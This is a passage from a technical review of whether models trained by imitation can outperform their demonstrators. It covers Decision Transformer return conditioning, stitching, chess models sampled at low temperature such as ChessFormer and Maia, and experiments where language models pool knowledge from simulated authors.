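Chen, Lu and colleagues also varied the requested return over a wide range and measured the return the Decision Transformer achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task, and almost identical in the video game Pong and on two simulated robots. The researchers report that in some games, such as Seaquest, the agent could respond to requests for returns above the best episode in its data, and they call it "sometimes capable of extrapolation". They plot these results but don't give exact figures.

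This is the most direct evidence that asking for a higher score than the data contain can work, and it is fairly weak. The main results for four Atari games give the requested and achieved scores, scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100.

| Game | Requested return compared with the best in the data | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | About the same | 267.5 | 138.9 |
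| Pong | About the same | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | About 5 times as high | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | About 5 times as high | 15.4 | 17.3 |

Asking for five times the best recorded return brought little or no improvement over plain imitation. The difference in Qbert is well within the variation between training runs. The games differ in other ways too, so the table can't show that asking for a lower return would have worked better.

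An agent can beat the best recorded episode without beating the demonstrator. The demonstrator here was another game-playing program, and the data contained only 1% of the moves it made while learning. It may well have played better episodes that were not in the sample. In Seaquest, the Decision Transformer was still at 2.5% of a professional's level, so there was much room for improvement.

A simple example shows how real extrapolation could happen. Suppose each right action in a 20-step task earns one point, and the demonstrator chooses the right action half the time. In episodes that scored 12, 60% of the actions are right, and in episodes that scored 15, 75% are. The best of 1,000 episodes will usually score about 17. A network that has learned the linear relationship between score and the share of right actions would choose the right action every time when asked for 20, a score that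 never occurs in its data. A request for 25 would be meaningless, because the same line would give a probability of 125%.

In this example the demonstrator already takes the right action half the time, and asking for a high score only makes the agent take it more consistently. Finding an action that nobody tried is much harder. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) reports that the Decision Transformer has limited ability to find a better action than those recorded in a given state.

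Later researchers have often requested no more than the highest return in their data. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses that return as the target on several benchmarks. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) sorts the returns of a dialogue model into bins and requests the top bin, so it cannot ask for more than the data contain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried requests of 80%, 100% and 120% of the maximum, but they report only the best setting for each task.

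### Ignored requests and combined episodes

A network may respond to an unfamiliar request as if it were the nearest familiar one. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) assumes this in a proof. In its two-step task, the best possible return is 2, but every recorded episode from the starting state earned 1. When asked for 2, the model acts as if asked for 1. Both first actions are equally common in the episodes that earned 1, so the model chooses between them at random.

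Brandfonbrener and colleagues found signs of similar behaviour in a simulated experiment where a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Some recorded episodes began at the test's starting position and went up, without reaching the goal. Others began on the left and reached it. No episode showed the whole route, so the agent had to join the first part of one episode to the second part of another, which researchers call stitching.

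The RvS agent managed this almost as well as the best methods. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a third group of episodes that started in the same place and went right, the agent did no better than one that only imitated the highest-scoring episodes. They conclude that its earlier success came from following the demonstrators' most common path, not from the high request. That path led the agent to an area where the request was familiar, and from there it headed for the goal. With the third group added, most demonstrators went the wrong way at the start, and the agent followed them.

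The Decision Transformer failed even in the easier version. Its input also includes the earlier part of the episode, and every recorded episode that began at the starting position had continued upwards past the turn. More generally, return conditioning has trouble with stitching because the label on an action depends on everything that happened afterwards, so good early actions get a low label if the demonstrator then did badly. Dynamic programming methods avoid this by estimating the value of each state separately, so they can use episodes that began elsewhere to learn that a state is promising.

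Stitching sometimes works, though. Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points and asked it for short routes to a goal. Its routes were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them combined pieces of different walks. This test was easier in two ways. The walkers moved at random, so how they had reached a point did not affect where they went next. The model also predicted which returns were achievable and favoured the higher ones, so it was much less likely to receive an impossible request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists stitching as the central limitation of these models.

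### Mistaking luck for skill

When the outcome depends on chance, a request for a high return can make an agent worse. Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between a sure 50 points and a gamble that pays 100 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 10 points on average. Every episode that earned 100 took the gamble, so the formula gives

p(gamble | 100) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

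An agent asked for 100 therefore always gambles and averages 10 points. An agent asked for 50 always takes the sure option and gets 50, while an imitator given no request averages 30. More data would not help, because every additional episode with a return of 100 would also be a gamble that paid off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a high request favours actions with a chance of a very high return over actions with a high average return.

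In this example, asking for 50 solves the problem, but sometimes no request does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two actions, each of which leads to either success or failure. Suppose the better action succeeds 90% of the time, but demonstrators choose it only 10% of the time. The rest of the time they choose the other action, which succeeds 10% of the time. The successful episodes are then split equally between the two actions, so an agent asked for success picks each half the time and succeeds in 50% of episodes. That is better than the demonstrators' 18% but below the 90% it could get by always choosing the better action.

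Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this problem with the Decision Transformer. In their gambling task, one action always earned 1 point and the other two lost points on average. The agent's best average was −0.02. In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, a game counted as won if the agent made a 128 tile. The agent won at most 57% of games, and training it on all 5 million moves in the data instead of 5% of them brought no improvement.

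Their solution, ESPER, groups episodes by how the agent behaved and labels each one with its group's average return. It tries to keep the groups from revealing how chance events turned out. In the example above, all the gambles would be labeled 10 and all the safe choices 50, so requesting the highest label would select the safe choice. ESPER got the full 1 point in the gambling task and won 81% of the games of 2048. It also did better than the Decision Transformer in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left one column unguarded, though Paster and colleagues give the Decision Transformer's best average there as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another.

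### Chess ratings above the human range

A chess rating is similar to ESPER's labels because it averages many games. A player can easily win one game by luck, for instance when the opponent falls for a crude trap. But a player no stronger than their opponents has less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 76 out of 100 games, the expected score for someone rated 200 points higher. A model asked for a high rating is therefore much less likely to imitate lucky gambles than a model asked for a win.

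The drawback of this protection is that a model can't use the rating to pick out a player's best attempts, as the Decision Transformer did with the random program's successes, because a 1500-rated player's best game is still labeled 1500. To exceed the best players through the rating alone, the model would have to extrapolate beyond the ratings in its data.

Both Allie and Maia-3 represent ratings in a way that allows such requests. Allie's strong vector stands for 3000, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues associate with top professionals, so it is at the top of the human range. Entering 3500 in the blending formula would give 120% of the strong vector minus 20% of the weak one. Maia-3's strong vector stands for 5000, which Monroe and colleagues call "engine-level". But their highest training category is everyone above 2600, and 2600 is as far from 5000 as it is from 200.

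Neither paper reports how well its model plays when asked for a rating above the human range. The highest fixed rating in Allie's games was 2500, and Monroe and colleagues report no games by Maia-3 at any requested rating. Other studies of rating-conditioned models also stay within human ratings. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses a model built for ratings from 400 to 2800, and Litman varied Maia-3's rating only up to 2500. The models in *Transcendence* received no ratings in training, so their results can't be used to test requests above the human range either.

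Allie's results suggest that asking for a rating higher than any in the training data would do little. Without search, Allie already fell well short of 2500, and raising the rating in the input can't make up for the missing calculation. It might still reduce careless mistakes if the network has learned that higher-rated players choose the obvious good move more reliably.

This would be simple to test because Monroe and colleagues have released their code. Maia-3 could play the same opponents at requested ratings of 2500, 3000, 4000 and 5000, sampling its moves at temperature 1 because greedy decoding can remove mistakes. If its strength levelled off near 2600, the network would probably be treating higher ratings like those it saw in training. An increase would be harder to interpret, because Maia-3 may have learned from the bots and flagged accounts that Carlson found above 3000. If so,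 a very high rating might lead it to imitate chess engines, which would be among its demonstrators.

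## Chess models sampled at low temperature

Besides conditioning a model on a higher rating than any in its data, one can seek play above the demonstrators' level by lowering the sampling temperature, which needs no rating labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models on games by weak players. At low temperatures, where the models nearly always chose their most likely move, two of them played far better than the strongest players in their data. The paper also proves when this can happen and shows that it can't happen at temperature 1.

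### A perfect imitator scores the average

Suppose there are k demonstrators, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that demonstrator i answers input x with y. In chess, x is the game so far and y is the next move. Each training example comes from a demonstrator picked at random, with equal chances for every input. A learner with unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent then reproduces the mixture:

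f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x)

A reward r(x,y) measures how good an answer is, for instance the chance of winning after a move. The score of any player f is its average reward on a set of test inputs, where p(x) is how often input x occurs:

R(f) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y f(y|x) · r(x,y)

The model beats the best demonstrator if R(f̂) is greater than the largest R(f_i). But R only multiplies probabilities by rewards and adds them up, so averaging the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their scores:

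R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

If three players choose the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, their imitator chooses it 40% of the time. An imitator can match the best player only if all the players are equally good.

The proof depends on the equal weights, so it fails if specialists produce most of the data in their own fields. It also treats every move as a separate test, but the same reasoning covers whole games. Suppose an imitator gives all players equal weight at the start and then infers from the moves it has made which player it is imitating. Sampling its moves one by one produces the same games as picking a player at random and letting that player play the whole game, so its score is again the players' average.

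### When the commonest answer wins

Lowering the temperature breaks this link with the average. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest average probability across the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning answer may have less than half of the support.

They prove that if this greedy choice scores higher than every demonstrator, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature. As the temperature falls, the model's score approaches the greedy score, so it must pass the best demonstrator's score before the temperature reaches zero.

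Zhang and colleagues describe two idealised cases in which greedy decoding scores higher than the demonstrators, though it doesn't always do so. In one, a single demonstrator knows the best answer but, with probability ρ, picks one at random instead. The best answer is still the most common for any ρ below 1, so greedy decoding always chooses it.

In the other case, several demonstrators have different strengths. Each plays perfectly in a different kind of position and at random everywhere else. Suppose there are five such players, five equally common kinds of position, and 30 legal moves in each position. In any position, one player always finds the best move and the other four each find it 1/30 of the time. The mixture therefore gives the best move a probability of (1 + 4/30)/5 = 22.7%, and every other move 2.7%. At temperature 1, the imitator finds the best move as often as each player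 does on average. With greedy decoding, it always finds the best move.

A vote can succeed even if every voter is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in a blog post with two players who prefer different blunders. Suppose each plays the best move 40% of the time and their preferred blunder 60% of the time. A greedy imitator of either player alone would always blunder. In an equal mixture of the two, the best move has a 40% probability and each blunder has 30%, so a greedy imitator of both always plays the best move.

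### Random errors and a shared blunder

In an example position with seven legal moves, every player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. This is the single noisy demonstrator with ρ = 0.7, who moves at random 70% of the time and otherwise plays the best move. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and renormalizes them, which raises the best move's probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01) = 73%, and greedy play raises it to 100%.

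Now suppose one of the other moves is a tempting blunder that every player chooses 45% of the time. The best move is still chosen 40% of the time, and the other five moves 3% each.

| Temperature | Best move, random errors | Best move, shared blunder | The blunder itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% | 62% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 100% |

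The players find the best move equally often in both cases, but greedy play is perfect in one and always blunders in the other. When the players share a blunder, lowering the temperature slightly helps a little because it removes the rare mistakes, but lowering it further makes play worse.

These figures use the standard definition of temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ. The formula printed in the paper applies the softmax function to probabilities instead of logits:

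exp(p_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(p_j/τ)

With random errors, this would give the best move a probability of 18% at temperature 1 and 23% at temperature 0.5, both lower than the original 40%. The mistake doesn't affect the proofs, because they use only the limit as τ approaches zero, where both formulas put all the probability on the most likely answer. The experiments probably used the standard definition, since the paper describes temperature 1 as the original distribution.

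### How common shared blunders are

Denoising depends on whether the players' errors concentrate on the same wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues state the condition as errors being uncorrelated, but independence between players isn't enough. In the shared-blunder example, every player could choose independently and the vote would still go to the blunder.

*Label Noise* (2024) shows that if the true label can always be predicted from the input, training directly on noisy labels produces a perfect classifier, given enough data, if and only if the true label remains the most common one for every input. With seven possible labels and evenly spread errors, up to six in seven labels can be wrong.

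An earlier experiment on handwritten digits shows how much label noise a real network can tolerate. In *Who Said What* (2017), a network trained on correct labels misclassified 1.01% of test digits. Changing half the training labels to random wrong digits raised the error to only 2.29%, and changing 80% raised it to 8.23%. At 80%, the right label was still the most common one for each digit, appearing on 20% of its images, while each wrong label appeared on about 9%. The network saw only one fixed label per image, so it must have learned from many similar images instead of averaging several labels for the same one. A chess model also has to learn from similar positions, because nearly every position after about move 15 is unique.

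Greedy play can beat the best demonstrator even if it still makes some mistakes. Suppose the shared blunder occurs in some positions and the random errors in the rest, and a player's score is how often they find the best move. Every player scores 40%. Greedy play scores 100% minus the share of positions with the shared blunder, so it beats every player as long as that share is below 60%.

Real players share blunders. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen open to capture, Maia's top choice is that exact move more than 25% of the time. If weak players simply chose good moves with random mistakes mixed in, nobody could predict their mistakes. A greedy Maia would play the blunders it predicts. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) describes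 a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. The nine Maia networks predict that players stop choosing it at a rating of about 1500.

So a vote among weak players should remove many of their mistakes, but certainly not all of them.

### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer models have 50 million parameters each. Their training games came from about a billion played on Lichess between January and October 2023. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games up to 1300, and a third on games up to 1500. The models processed the moves and result as text, one character at a time. Their input included no ratings, picture of the board or rules.

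The researchers tested the models against Stockfish at three of its weaker levels. They first measured the strength of these levels by having Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots. This gave ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points. Each model then played 100 games against each level, at temperatures ranging from 0.001 to 1.5. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

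At temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000.) Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The temperature comparison is the most convincing part of the experiment because the network, the data and the opponents all stayed the same. It also makes the results hard to explain by skill inference. A cleanly played opening might well lead the model to predict the moves of stronger players, but at best it would then imitate players at the rating cap of its training data. For ChessFormer 1000, that cap is 450 to 500 points below the rating it reached.

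Two details of the test probably hurt performance at low temperatures. The first is that a model gets five attempts to propose a legal move. At temperature 0.001, a model that proposes an illegal move will almost certainly repeat it on every attempt, while at temperature 1 it has a real chance of finding a legal one.

The model also writes moves one character at a time, so greedy decoding doesn't always find the most likely move. In the example with random errors, suppose the best move is by the queen and the other six are all by knights. Chess notation starts knight moves with N and queen moves with Q, so N has a probability of 60% and Q only 40%. Greedy decoding therefore writes N and then plays one of the bad moves. The proofs assume a vote over whole moves, which this model only approximates.

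### What low temperature changed in the games

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish's lowest level. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The table gives the averages, along with how often the model chose one of Stockfish's top moves.

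| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain was 2.15 ± 0.17 percentage points per move. It came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, some above 5 points. We would expect this if low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders. The gain also accumulates over the roughly 38 moves the model made per game.

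Even at the lowest temperature, ChessFormer 1000 played Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. This is far from the idealised proofs, in which greedy play is perfect because the most common answer is always the best one. To outplay the players it imitates, the model only has to favour moves that are better than their individual choices, which at this level are often poor.

Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that the model found ideas beyond its demonstrators. Their analysis compares the model with itself at a higher temperature, so it also doesn't show whether the model's moves were better than those of the best available player in each position. Testing that would require moves from many players rated near 1000 in the same positions.

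### Why ChessFormer 1500 gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. They measured diversity by entropy, which is high when players' choices are spread evenly over many moves and zero when everyone plays the same move. For each position, they divided the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of legal moves. The average of this ratio fell when the cap rose from 1000 to 1300, and fell again at 1500.

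This only weakly supports their explanation. They could measure entropy only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. These come mostly from openings, where many players rely on memory, and from endgames, so much of the middlegame, where many games are decided, is missing. There are also only three datasets, so anything that rises or falls steadily with the cap would fit equally well.

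Helpful and harmful disagreement can also have the same entropy. In the random-error example, the entropy is 90% of the maximum. It would be the same if the move with 40% were a blunder and the best move were one of the six with 10%, but greedy play would then always blunder. Players may also disagree because several moves are equally good, and then a vote doesn't improve play.

The paper's proof shows that denoising can work with a single inconsistent demonstrator, so a diverse group of people isn't strictly necessary. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from differences between players and how much from each player's inconsistency.

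The datasets seem to be nested, so ChessFormer 1500 could learn from the same kinds of games as the other two models, and from better ones. Yet all three ended up at a rating of about 1500, perhaps because a network of this size, playing without a board, can't do much better.

Badanin's results are evidence against a hard limit at that level. Badanin tested the public copy of ChessFormer 1500 and the larger of Karvonen's chess models, which has about the same number of parameters and also reads games character by character. Karvonen's model was trained on games without the 1500 cap. Its rating was 140 points higher against Stockfish, and 144 points higher when games against other programs were included. The two models may differ in other aspects of their training, but the comparison suggests that stronger demonstrators still help a network of this kind.

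Zhang and colleagues also suggest an explanation that seems more plausible: a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. If beginners lose mainly through lapses that most other beginners would avoid, a vote will help them a great deal. Stronger players have fewer such lapses, and they mostly lack the knowledge and calculation of even stronger players, which their peers lack too.

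### A toy classifier and a reading test

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small artificial experiment where they could control diversity directly. The task was to assign random lists of 100 numbers to ten classes defined by a fixed linear rule. Each of five artificial demonstrators used this rule with its own random errors added to the coefficients. A simple linear model learned from 10,000 examples, each labelled by a randomly chosen demonstrator. It beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators' errors were large and the temperature was low.

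The results from the five artificial demonstrators are cleaner evidence for voting between demonstrators than the chess results are. Each artificial demonstrator always gives the same answer to the same input, so there is no inconsistency within one demonstrator to remove, and all the improvement has to come from differences between the five. But their errors are independent by construction, which we can't assume about people.

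In another test, language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages and scored higher at lower temperatures. This shows that low temperature helps outside chess. It doesn't show that any model beat its demonstrators, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done on these questions. A model worse than all of them could improve by the same amount.

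### How reliable the ratings are

The sampling error is considerable but too small to explain the main result. A 1500-rated player should score about 43% against a 1552-rated opponent, 12% against 1842 and 2% against 2142, so most of the information comes from the 100 games against the weakest Stockfish level. The margin of error is roughly 55 points either way, or about 70 including the uncertainty in Stockfish's own rating. ChessFormer 1300 exceeded its rating cap by around 200 points, and ChessFormer 1000 by more than twice that.

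A larger concern is that the models played only Stockfish. When Stockfish plays below full strength, it mixes deliberate mistakes into strong moves, which is not how weak people play. In Badanin's tests, changing the opponent reversed the ranking of two models. Against Stockfish, ChessFormer 1500 rated 1733 and Maia-2, set to its highest rating category, rated 1657. Badanin's own base model then played 1,000 games against each, scoring 65.3% against Maia-2 and 86.5% against ChessFormer 1500. By that measure, ChessFormer 1500 is about 210 points weaker than Maia-2, instead of 76 points stronger.

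A discrepancy of nearly 300 points is larger than ChessFormer 1300's margin over its cap, though that doesn't prove the result wrong. Zhang and colleagues set Stockfish's ratings using games on Lichess, which should remove some of the problem, but those games were against bots, not people. ChessFormer 1000's margin is large enough that an error of this size wouldn't erase it. For ChessFormer 1300, games against people would be much more convincing.

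Badanin's test is the closest to an independent replication, but it covers only the model that failed to exceed its rating cap. Its score of 1733 doesn't contradict that failure, because it is on an engine scale that doesn't correspond to Lichess ratings. Badanin also restricted the model to legal moves, which removed one of the handicaps in the original test. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the 1000 and 1300 caps.

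### Maia bots that always play their top move

The Maia bots provide independent evidence from games against people. Zhang and colleagues write that the bot running Maia 1100 was the main inspiration for their work. The model learned from players rated between 1100 and 1199, but the bot consistently reaches about 1500. Player pages on Lichess have shown it at 1520 in bullet, the fastest games, and 1510 in rapid, alongside its blitz rating of 1446.

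Anderson and colleagues compare playing against Maia 1100 to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for ChessFormer.

Some of the bot's advantage may come from not facing time pressure, rather than from voting. Badanin reports that 24.5% of blitz games on Lichess end because a player runs out of time. Human players' ratings reflect those losses and the rushed moves players make to avoid them. A bot that answers instantly avoids both. Time pressure can't explain ChessFormer's improvement at low temperatures, since the model was free of it at every temperature.

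Maia 1900, the strongest Maia, plays below the level of its training games, although Anderson and colleagues write that every Maia plays above that level. It has had a blitz rating of 1686 on Lichess, more than 200 points below the weakest players it learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maias outperform the players they imitate, but that the models' strength rises much less than the players' from one training set to the next. They judged Maia 1900 to be clearly below the level of the players it imitates in everything except bullet, where people have little time to think ahead.

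The two bots' blitz ratings show this compression, with an 800-point difference between their training bands shrinking to 240 points in play. If we draw a straight line between the two, a Maia bot would be exactly as strong as its demonstrators at a rating of just under 1600. This is a rough estimate because it uses only two points, with ratings from different times, but ChessFormer also stopped gaining somewhere near this rating.

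The most likely reason is calculation. Jacob and colleagues added a tree search to Maia that stayed close to the network's own predictions and, unlike the search in the original Maia study, made them more accurate. The best settings improved move-matching accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for 1100-rated players, 0.5 for 1500-rated players and 1.1 for 1900-rated players. With both sides sampling at temperature 1, some settings also won more than 90% of games against the plain network while still predicting human moves better. Sampling at low temperature can't replace this kind of looking ahead. Greedy play also left Allie well short of 2500.

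Badanin's imitation of Magnus Carlsen is a more extreme case. Badanin fine-tuned a chess model on 17,561 of Carlsen's online games and had it always play its most likely move. Against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, the model performed at 1903, scoring about 36%. Carlsen would win nearly every game against such an opponent. The model had performed at 1890 before fine-tuning, so training on Carlsen's games made no measurable difference to its strength. Removing Carlsen's rare mistakes doesn't help such a model much, because they aren't what limits it.

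Greedy play, which always takes the model's top move, may make a sparring partner too strong at low target ratings and too weak at high ones. Hsueh and Ikeda found that, for a network trained on human Go games, a setting between plain sampling and greedy play came closer to the desired strength than either.

### Noisy demonstrators over a whole game

The proofs by Zhang and colleagues assume that training data is unlimited and that test positions are like those in training. Neither assumption is safe for a model that plays better than its demonstrators, because it will reach positions that they rarely reach.

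Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how noise in recorded games affects imitation. They assume that a good player produced the data, but that each recorded move has probability η of coming from a source of noise instead. The imitator's goal is to play as well as the good player would without the noise. They prove that an imitator that only has recorded games may need a number of games proportional to (1 − η)^−(H+2), which grows exponentially with the number of moves per game, H. For 40 moves, this factor is about 80 if η is 10% and about 3 million if η is 30%.

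The reason is that clean games become extremely rare. At a noise level of 30%, a player makes 40 clean moves in a row about once in 1.6 million games, so the recorded games contain almost none of the later positions that an error-free player would reach.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and it doesn't contradict the ChessFormer experiment. To beat its cap, ChessFormer 1000 only had to outplay 1000-rated players, whereas the theorem is about matching a player who never makes these errors. Chess positions also resemble one another, so a network can apply what it learned in one game to another. But the theorem suggests that low temperature alone may miss much of the possible improvement, especially late in long games.

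Sriraman and colleagues show that a learner can avoid the exponential scaling if the noisy demonstrator helps during training. The learner plays by itself, and the demonstrator gives a move for each position it reaches. The moves are as noisy as before, but they now cover the positions that the learner's own play produces. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, this did about as well as ordinary imitation when the demonstrator was reliable and much better when it was noisy. The chess equivalent would be to let ChessFormer 1000 play at low temperature, ask 1000-rated players what they would play in its positions, and train it on their answers.

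## Models trained on many authors who each know a part

A vote among weak chess players works because they all attempt the same task but make different mistakes. Writers also differ in what they know. One person could answer only a small part of the questions answered in a large collection of text, so a model trained on the whole collection might outperform every contributor by pooling their knowledge.

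Abreu and colleagues describe three ways an imitator can beat all of its demonstrators. Skill denoising relies on the kind of voting that helped the chess models. Skill selection works because people write mostly about what they know, so most text on a subject comes from those who understand it. Skill generalization combines what different people know to answer questions that none of them could alone.

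### An invented encyclopedia

To control who knew what, Abreu and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by facts such as "the place of death of X is Y". They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and used GPT-4o-mini to invent new names for everything, so that no model could have learned the facts earlier. The graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts.

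Each simulated author has its own copy of the graph with some facts wrong. A program creates these errors by swapping one entity for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The simulated authors then write paragraphs, each listing the facts about one entity. For the first two routes, Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

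### Authors who are mostly wrong

In the denoising experiment, every author wrote about everything, knew the same share of the facts and made independent errors. With 100 authors who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single author's, as the theorem for equally weighted demonstrators predicts.

The number of authors matters a lot. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 authors know the correct answer, and the other 80 give wrong answers spread over many entities. With only five authors, there is a 33% chance that nobody knows the fact and a 41% chance that exactly one does. When only one author knows it, the correct answer has no more support than any of the wrong ones.

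Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and a vote would keep those misconceptions, just as it keeps a blunder that many chess players make.

### Authors who write about what they know

Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, provided that those people rarely write about the subject. The earlier example of the cryptographer and the lawyer worked this way, with a plain imitator beating both at temperature 1. Now suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two. If each writes nine tenths of the text on their own field, the imitator scores

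0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

That is 24 points more than either author.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two authors, a and b. Let r_a(x) be a's average score on question x, and g(a|x) the share of the text on x that a wrote. A plain imitator can beat both authors only if

E_x[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E_x is the average over test questions. Whoever is better at a question must, on the whole, also write more about it.

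| Share of the text on each field written by its specialist | Value of the condition | Imitator's score | Each author's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 84% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.48 | 36% | 60% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time in both fields, the lawyer is right 30% of the time in both, and the doctor writes nine tenths of the text. The condition still comes to 0.48 and the imitator still scores 84%, but the doctor now scores 90%. To beat the doctor, the imitator must gain more from the lawyer's text where the lawyer is better than it loses where the lawyer is worse, and here the lawyer is never better. The proof adds this requirement to the matching one for beating the lawyer, and the sum can be positive when only one of them holds.

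Selection follows from the mixture formula, because the topic of a prompt is evidence about who is writing. A question about kidneys already makes a doctor the likely author. This may be another reason telling a model that it is a physicist helps so little with physics questions.

In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each author different accuracies in different clusters. A parameter α sets how closely authors keep to their expertise. An author whose accuracy in a cluster is s writes down each fact there with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, authors write down no facts from clusters they know nothing about, and at α = 0.8 they write down a fifth of those facts. The model's accuracy rose with α. With enough authors, it was nearly perfect, even when each author knew just 1% of the graph.

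At that level, it takes many authors just to cover everything. If each author knew 1% of the clusters completely and nothing else, 100 authors would leave about 37% of the clusters unknown to anyone, and 500 would leave less than 1%.

The experiment does not fully separate selection from denoising. If each author knows a tenth of the clusters perfectly and nothing about the rest, all the text is correct at α = 1, but only 36% is correct at α = 0.8, so a plain imitator would score 36% there. However, Abreu and colleagues used greedy decoding and describe making wrong facts by the same random swaps as before, so voting could still recover many of the right answers. Giving all the non-specialists the same wrong belief, or sampling at temperature 1, would show how much selection achieves alone.

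### Choosing between grandmasters

Chess players also specialise, since they steer their games into openings they have studied. *Mixture of Masters* tests whether a model benefits from switching between players. The researchers made ten copies of Karvonen's 50-million-parameter chess model and trained each copy further on one grandmaster's games. They joined five of the strongest copies into one network and added a router, which selects two of the five at each stage of the computation.

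Against Stockfish's weakest level, the original model scored 54.1%, the best single-grandmaster copy 65.6% and the combined network 69.1%. The combined network also beat a model trained on all the grandmasters' games together. Networks of the same design did worse when their parts were trained on random selections of the same games, so separating the games by player seems to have helped.

None of this shows a model beating its demonstrators. The grandmasters' average rating was 2817, and they would win almost every game against Stockfish at that level. The lead over the best single copy is also only 3.5 points, which could come from making fewer illegal moves rather than from choosing better between players. An illegal move lost the game at once, and blocking illegal moves raised the single-grandmaster copies' scores by 11 to 15 points.

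*Mixture of Masters* also adds a router, which a plain imitator does not have. In the doctor and lawyer example, a plain imitator needs no router, because the shares of text it learns determine which author it follows. *Mixture of Masters* is therefore evidence that differences between players are useful, but not that ordinary imitation makes use of them.

### Questions that no author can answer

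To test skill generalization, Abreu and colleagues used questions that require two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One author knew who wrote the film, and another knew which award that person won. Each author here knew one cluster and made no errors.

The researchers trained a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-fact statements in which one author knew both facts, to teach the model the form of the task. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but it got 34% right on questions that required combining facts known by different authors.

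Some of that 34% may come from shortcuts. A model can guess the most common entity of the right type, or pick something that appears next to the film elsewhere in the data. Abreu and colleagues put the baseline for such shortcuts at 20%. If the model answered that 20% of questions by shortcut, it solved only about 18% of the rest by combining facts.

Writing the paragraphs in more varied language raised the score to 37%, while varying the two-fact statements made no difference. Accuracy rose much more, to over 60%, when the model could write out the middle step, here the screenwriter's name, before the award. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalization into selection, because each step is now a question that some author can answer. The model has to supply only one fact at a time, and it can use the previous result from the text it has just written.

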